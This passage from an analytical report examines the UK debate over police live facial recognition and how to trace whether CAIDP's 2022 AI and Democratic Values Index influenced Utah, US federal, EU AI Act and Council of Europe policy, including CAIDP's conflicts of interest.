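Campaigners add that some risks are too high for any safeguard to be enough. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a group that defends freedom of expression, explains that people call for red lines partly because certain uses disproportionately affect historically marginalised groups. It distinguishes these calls from calls for a moratorium, which would only pause a technology.

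In Britain, the argument is mostly about scale and law. In *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners*, Big Brother Watch objects that police scanned more than three million people in London in a year, treating innocent passers-by like suspects, and that Parliament has never passed a law on live facial recognition. It also complains that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. Those people were not necessarily misidentified, because police also use the system to look for missing people.

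EFF, an American digital rights group, goes further than CAIDP and wants a ban on all government use of face recognition in the UK. Its reasons include the privacy regulator's concerns about technical bias and about where the police get the pictures on their watchlists. Privacy International's *Toward Regulation* calls for more limited legislation, with clear rules and restrictions on certain uses. It would therefore be a mistake to cite all opponents of present practice as supporters of a ban.

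### The case for regulated use

Police forces defend facial recognition by pointing to its results. According to The Sun (Malaysia), Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, calls live facial recognition an effective tool that has led to well over 1,000 arrests since the start of 2024. At the launch of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Assessing police use of facial recognition technology* (2022), the researchers said police justify the technology as a way to prevent threats to public security and find missing and wanted people. The government has made a similar argument about public order. As prime minister, Keir Starmer promised "a national capability across police forces to tackle violent disorder", including wider use of facial recognition, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI facial recognition surveillance in the UK*, which is critical of the plan.

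The Metropolitan Police also rejects the idea that it watches everyone. When it began live deployments in 2020, it promised to use the technology only where intelligence suggested it would find serious offenders. The watchlist is limited, but the cameras scan every face that passes, and CAIDP's recommendation doesn't settle which of these facts determines whether the practice counts as mass surveillance.

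Gikay (2026), an academic who responded to a Home Office consultation, makes the strongest argument against a ban. Without deployments, he writes, police could not have arrested over 900 wanted people in one year or carried out two independent audits of how fairly the system treats different groups. He argues that bans and moratoria would also prevent anyone from gathering the evidence needed to write good rules. The Cambridge audit partly supports his argument, since the researchers could examine deployments only because they had taken place, but they found that the police had not met the standards.

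Regulated use also requires adequate rules, and Britain's are weak. In 2020 a court found South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition unlawful because of "fundamental deficiencies" in the legal framework, according to City AM's *AI watchdog slams government over facial recognition rollout*. A representative of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told the paper that police use still lacked an adequate governance framework. The ruling supports Privacy International's demand for legislation more directly than it supports a permanent ban, because better laws could in theory fix the deficiencies.

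The arrests are a real benefit, but their number doesn't show that facial recognition meets the Assembly's test of necessity. If Gikay's 900 arrests and Big Brother Watch's three million scans refer to about the same year, as they appear to, London's police made roughly one arrest for every 3,300 faces scanned. To pass the test, the police would also have to show that they could not reasonably have found the people they arrested by less intrusive means.

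## How to check its use in EU and US policy debates

A claim that the 2022 edition influenced policy can mean that someone gave the report to policymakers, that someone cited it in an argument, or that it changed a decision. A copy in a legislature's files is enough to prove that policymakers were given the report, and a footnote or quotation proves that someone cited it. To prove that it changed a decision, you need something that connects the decision to the index, such as a committee report that credits it.

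Dates rule out some claims that a statement refers to the 2022 edition. CAIDP released that edition on 10 April 2023, so earlier statements normally refer to an older one, and statements after 4 April 2024 may refer to the next one.

A search for the index's title will also find references to a blog post with a similar title, which could be mistaken for references to the index. Rotenberg and Merve Hickok, CAIDP's chair, published the post, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values: Next Steps for the United States*, for the Council on Foreign Relations in August 2022. For example, CAIDP (2023) cites it in a statement of 3 March 2023 to the National AI Advisory Committee, a US federal advisory body.

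| Use | Date | Edition | Highest level with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive summary in the Utah Legislature's papers | Probably May 2023 | 2022 | Given to policymakers |
| Hickok's testimony to a House subcommittee | 8 March 2023 | The previous one | None for the 2022 edition |
| CAIDP's web page on its comments to a US agency | June 2023 | 2022 | Cited in an argument |
| Debate on the EU AI Act | April 2023 to May 2024 | No known citation | None |

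### The Utah papers

The Utah Legislature's papers for its 2023 interim meetings, held between the annual sessions, include the executive summary of the 2022 edition. The copy lists no committee, sender or purpose.

The summary's most likely recipient is the Public Utilities, Energy, and Technology Interim Committee. The Utah Legislature's *Agenda* (2023) for the committee's 17 May meeting gives 20 minutes to Lorraine Kisselburgh, who chaired CAIDP's board. The Utah Legislature's *Interim Highlights* (2023), a newsletter about that month's meetings, reports that CAIDP discussed the policy frameworks available for regulating AI. The summary was probably background reading for her talk, but the newsletter doesn't link to it. The committee's minutes might show whether members received it.

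The newsletter records no action after the three talks on AI, although the committee opened a bill file on cybersecurity at the same meeting. The *Revised Agenda* (2023) for the committee's next meeting, on 14 June, covers utilities and energy but not AI. Utah's Business and Labor committee added AI to its list of study topics in May, but the newsletter does not connect this to CAIDP.

Utah passed an AI law in 2024. Its sponsors, Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss, had assembled their own AI task force in June 2023, according to TechBuzz News (2024), so anyone who credits CAIDP's index with the law would have to show that the sponsors or their task force used it. The law created a state laboratory that gathers data from companies and academics to find out which policies work before recommending them. The bill, *S.B. 149* (2024), also has a section on liability and generative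 AI.

The summary was also an odd fit for a state legislature, because all eight of its recommendations are for countries. Its most relevant passage for Utah may have been a finding that California's privacy law and European rules include explicit provisions for AI.

### Hickok's testimony in Congress

Hickok testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and information technology a month before the 2022 edition came out. In *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hickok (2023) said the index covered 75 countries, as the 2022 edition does, but her footnote leads to the edition of February 2022, which covers 50. The official record, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Advances in AI* (2023), shows that she repeated the figure of 75 in her oral statement. A reader who has only the transcript could easily attach her testimony to the wrong edition. CAIDP adds to the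 confusion by dating the testimony to 8 March 2022 in its list of public statements.

Hickok mentioned the index to introduce her organisation and did not use any country's score as evidence, but some of her criticisms of the United States concern subjects the index rates. She said the country had been slow to implement safeguards for fundamental rights, and that the National AI Advisory Committee had been reluctant to gather public opinions. She also urged the White House budget office to move ahead with long-delayed rules on how federal agencies use AI.

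In closing remarks that CAIDP quotes, Gerry Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, referred to what he had heard from Hickok and another witness about the need for "some federal intervention". Hickok was the Democrats' own witness, so Connolly's agreement isn't surprising. He was also responding to her testimony, not to the index.

The hearing also shows why a shared position does little to prove that one side got it from the other. Nancy Mace, the Republican chair, called in her opening statement for a clear legal framework to hold companies accountable for their AI systems, and Hickok asked for much the same thing later in the hearing. But Mace told the room that ChatGPT had written her statement, so she had not got the idea from CAIDP.

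Claims of success also need checking. Hickok told the subcommittee that a committee of G7 digital ministers had "accepted" CAIDP's recommendations for the 2023 summit in Japan. "Accepted" could mean that officials adopted the recommendations or only received them, and her footnote cites CAIDP's own statement to the G7. In either case, the ministers' committee acted before the 2022 edition came out.

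### Later statements to Congress and federal agencies

The clearest citation of the 2022 edition comes from CAIDP itself. On 11 April 2023, the day after the release, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, asked for comments on how to make AI systems accountable. CAIDP submitted its comments on 12 June. Its web page about the consultation, *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023), lists the "AI and Democratic Values Index (2023)" as a reference and quotes the country report on the United States.

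The label is ambiguous, but the excerpt appears to come from the 2022 edition. It describes the White House's October 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as recent and doesn't mention President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

In the excerpt, CAIDP calls US policymaking on AI opaque and criticises the country for having no legal framework for AI safeguards and no federal privacy agency. It also credits the administration with encouraging agencies to gather public input. The criticisms support one of CAIDP's main points to NTIA, that accountability measures will have no meaningful effect without clear legal standards and enforceable remedies.

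This is enough for the second level, but the citation is on a web page, so anyone who wants to say that CAIDP cited the index in its formal comments should check the filed document. Any evidence for the third level would be in NTIA's response. CAIDP advises commenters to evaluate the outcome, because they are entitled to a "reasoned response" from the agency.

CAIDP lists several other statements from the period when the 2022 edition was the latest:

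- to the White House budget office, on rules for federal AI use (24 April 2023)
- to the Senate, on AI and human rights (13 June 2023)
- to the Senate Rules Committee, on AI and elections (27 September 2023)
- to the Senate Commerce Committee, on the Federal Trade Commission and AI (27 September 2023)
- to the Senate Banking Committee, on AI and housing (31 January 2024)

These are the best places to look for further citations. The list shows that CAIDP wrote to these bodies, but you would have to read each statement to see whether it cites the index.

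### The EU AI Act

CAIDP was campaigning on European AI law well before the 2022 edition existed, so the positions it took then can't have come from that edition. It supported a European citizens' initiative to ban biometric mass surveillance in March 2021 and commented on the proposed AI Act that July. In October 2022 it posted its own campaign for a ban on facial surveillance and other forms of mass biometric identification.

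There is less evidence for the period between the release and the Act's adoption in May 2024. CAIDP's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a page about its work on the law, shows Brando Benifei at a conference at Harvard on 1 December 2023, a week before negotiators reached a deal. Benifei was one of the two members who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, but the page is at most evidence that he and CAIDP were in contact.

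No citation of the 2022 edition by a member or committee of the Parliament has been found, nor has one in CAIDP's own statements on the Act from those months. One may still exist, because parliamentary papers are numerous and footnotes are hard to search. Without one, there is no basis for saying the edition influenced the Act.

CAIDP and the Parliament did both want to ban identifying people in public spaces in real time. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted its negotiating text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*. CDT, a digital rights group, explains that the text included a full ban on the practice. The vote came two months after CAIDP's release, but many other groups and Europe's data protection authorities also wanted the ban.

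The final Act is weaker than the Parliament's text:

| Practice | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people live in public spaces | Full ban | Ban for police, with exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Identifying people from recordings | Ban, except for serious crimes with a court's approval | Legal, under the rules for high-risk systems |
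| Building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images online | Ban | Ban |
| Using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions | Ban | Ban, with a narrow exception for police |

Police can use live identification under one of the exceptions only if a national law allows it and, except in emergencies, a court or an independent authority has approved it first. The ban doesn't cover private companies, whose use of the technology falls mainly under data protection law.

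CAIDP therefore got part of what it wanted. Police use was one of the biggest obstacles in the negotiations, and some lawmakers held out for a complete ban, according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. The Parliament's negotiators assured colleagues that the deal ruled out biometric mass surveillance. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, objected that the Act leaves most such practices legal and, for the first time in the EU, sets conditions for using them.

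AlgorithmWatch (2024) published a statement in which civil society groups compared the final text with their joint demands. Such a comparison can show how much of what a campaign demanded is in the text, but not who persuaded the lawmakers.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). Its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. After the Act's adoption, CAIDP's European branch asked the EU's AI Office to define the prohibited practices more clearly in its guidelines. If the guidelines reflect that request, CAIDP may have influenced how the law is interpreted, but this would not show that it influenced the Act itself.

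### The other recommendations

Facial recognition is the subject of only one of the eight recommendations in the 2022 summary. In the other seven, the Center for AI and Digital Policy calls on countries to:

- establish national AI policies that implement democratic values
- ensure public participation in AI policymaking and independent oversight of AI systems
- guarantee fairness, accountability and transparency in all AI systems
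- commit to these principles when they develop, buy and use AI for public services
- curtail the deployment of lethal autonomous weapons
- begin to implement the UNESCO Recommendation
- establish a comprehensive, legally binding convention for AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, now has a **binding convention** on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The recommendation did not start this work, because the organisation was already developing legal standards for AI in 2021, when CAIDP sent its committee a statement. CAIDP reported that the committee later finalised the convention, which opened for signature in September 2024.

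The convention binds countries that ratify it, but it covers less than CAIDP wanted. In its comments to NTIA, CAIDP asked for a treaty that would ensure accountability "across the public and private sectors". The convention applies to public authorities and companies acting for them, but lets each country choose how to address risks from other companies. It doesn't cover national defence.

CAIDP now campaigns for governments to sign and ratify the convention. Signing is close to endorsement in the index's sense, because a country isn't bound until it ratifies. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe members. Before saying that a country has accepted the convention's obligations, a writer should check the Council of Europe's list of ratifications.

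**Implementation of the UNESCO Recommendation** is harder to trace, because governments can begin it in many ways. UNESCO published its Readiness Assessment Methodology in 2023, the year CAIDP made its recommendation, but the 2021 Recommendation had already committed UNESCO to developing the methodology. A country that completes an assessment may therefore be following UNESCO rather than CAIDP.

The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2022, which would partly explain a low US mark on this metric in the 2022 edition. The US rejoined in July 2023 and announced two years later that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

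### Rating governments while lobbying them

In a letter to the National AI Advisory Committee, CAIDP (2022) describes itself as an "independent non-profit organization" that advises national governments and international organisations, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the EU. The letter also quotes the US country report from the previous edition. "Independent" here can mean that no government controls CAIDP, but CAIDP still had a stake in what governments decide, since it was asking the committee to act on its views.

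One of the index's five stated objectives is to encourage all countries to make AI trustworthy and human-centric, so the ratings are partly meant to persuade. The risk is that CAIDP chooses questions that reward governments for agreeing with it. The clearest example is the metric it later added for endorsing the Council of Europe treaty, which CAIDP itself promotes. CAIDP also scores countries on how well they follow OECD and UNESCO texts, and Hickok told Congress that CAIDP advises both organisations.

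CAIDP's interests can also affect the country reports. In the US report, CAIDP criticises the Federal Trade Commission for failing to act on several pending complaints about AI. The excerpt doesn't say who filed them, but CAIDP had filed a complaint about OpenAI with the agency in March 2023. The criticism may be fair, but CAIDP is not a neutral judge of how quickly the agency should act.

The summary also includes a finding that NGOs are "powerful advocates for the public" whose work in Europe has strengthened democratic institutions. CAIDP is itself an NGO that does such work, and the summary gives no example of a decision that changed because of it.

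CAIDP's best defence is that it uses publicly available sources, so anyone can check a country report against its footnotes. Its positions are also public, which makes it easier to guess the direction of any bias. CAIDP placed the United Kingdom in Tier II in 2020 despite live facial recognition in London, which is some evidence that it does not mark down governments for resisting its campaigns.

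Public sources do not remove the problem entirely, because CAIDP's researchers still decide which ones to use and whether they justify a "yes" or a "partially". When CAIDP cites the index in a statement to a government, the statement and the index count as one source.
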